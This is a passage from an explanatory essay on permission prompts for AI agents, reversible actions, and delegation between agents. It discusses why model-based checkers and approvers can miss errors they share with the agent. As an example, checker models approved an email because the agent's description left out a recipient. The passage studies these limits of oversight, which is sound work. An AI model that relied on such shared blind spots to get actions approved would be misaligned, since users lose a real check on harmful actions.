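Asking about the reversible move wastes time, since even a user who noticed every error would save only a tenth of a minute. Asking about the deletion saves time overall if Maya notices more than one error in six, or about 17%. If she notices 13%, asking takes slightly more time than it saves.

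She would do better still if the agent kept the files in the holding folder for 30 days before deleting them, without asking her. If she discovers nine mistakes out of ten in that time, her expected loss is 0.02 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 300), or about 0.7 minutes, less than a quarter of the expected loss with the best prompt. Making an action reversible, where possible, is usually better than asking permission.

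Needless prompts also make the necessary ones less effective. If frequent questions about moving files lowered Maya's rate of noticing errors from 65% to 30%, she would lose another 2.1 minutes on average per deletion request, plus the time she spent answering the questions.

Among the reports of file misuse with a known outcome, 40% involved data or secrets that the user could not fully recover, though people are more likely to report severe losses. Minutes are also a poor measure of some harms, such as a leaked medical record, especially when they affect someone other than the person who clicked "approve". A prompt may be justified for such harms even when it is expected to take more time than it saves.

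### When the requester is a model

An agent that passes part of its task to a second agent becomes a requester itself. Suppose Maya's agent tells a helper to "delete files that nobody has opened for a year". The helper reads this back correctly and the first agent confirms it, but the helper still deletes Maya's lease because the first agent had misunderstood her. Air traffic controllers make the same type of error when they approve an accurate readback of their own wrong instruction.

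A model that checks another model's plan may share its misreading. Suppose the checker shares a fraction *k* of the misreadings and notices a fraction *d* of the rest. Then

*n* = *d* × (1 − *k*)

A checker that catches 90% of the misreadings it does not share, and none of those it does, would catch 81% of all misreadings if it shared 10% of them. If it shared 70%, it would catch only 27%, which is less than people caught when they judged finished work from the chat alone. Telling the checker to be more careful could raise the 90% to 100%, but it would still catch only 30% of all misreadings.

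Wang and colleagues describe using one language model to guard another as a circular dependency, because whatever misleads the agent may also mislead the guard. Neither model has access to facts the user never wrote down, they add, so they argue that people must stay involved. In April 2026, they found that none of the 21 production systems relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Kodathala and colleagues note that some deployed agents now use language models as approvers.

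Having a model from another company check an agent's action may not remove a shared error. In one experimental example, the agent's description of an email left out one of the recipients. All 15 models, from nine companies, approved the email when they read that description and refused it when they saw the recipients in the actual tool call. They made the same mistake because they had the same incomplete information.

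The YoloFS results support the same conclusion. A single model ran the commands and judged their effects, and it caught 8 of 11 harmful changes once it could see them, so even a self-check can be useful when it draws on fresh evidence. The three changes it accepted were the ones that seemed to fit the goal, where the error lay in the model's understanding of the task. ProvenanceGuard tries to avoid this problem by hiding the proposed action from its checker.

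Agents can also confirm a division of work with each other. In *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents cooperate in the game Minecraft, and each knows something about the task that the other does not. One agent sends a proposal in a compact, fixed format, listing the steps it will take and those it wants its partner to take. The software accepts the agreement only if the two sides' steps fit together. It later checks the agents' inventories to confirm, for example, that one agent gave the other the planks.

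With small trained models, pairs using the fixed format completed as many tasks as pairs that exchanged free-form messages, and the median time to reach an agreement fell by 68%. Like standard phrasing on the radio, the fixed format leaves less to interpret. But Zhu and colleagues did not count how many misunderstandings the exchange exposed, so their results show that agents agreed faster but not whether they caught errors. They gave separate scores for keeping the agreement and for completing the task, because two agents can agree on the wrong division of work and carry it out perfectly.

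Passing along the person's original words with each delegated instruction can reduce such errors. A helper that received "clean up the old files" as well as the order to delete could notice that the first agent had chosen one meaning of "old" and report this before deleting anything. It still could not know which meaning Maya intended, so one of the agents would have to ask her.
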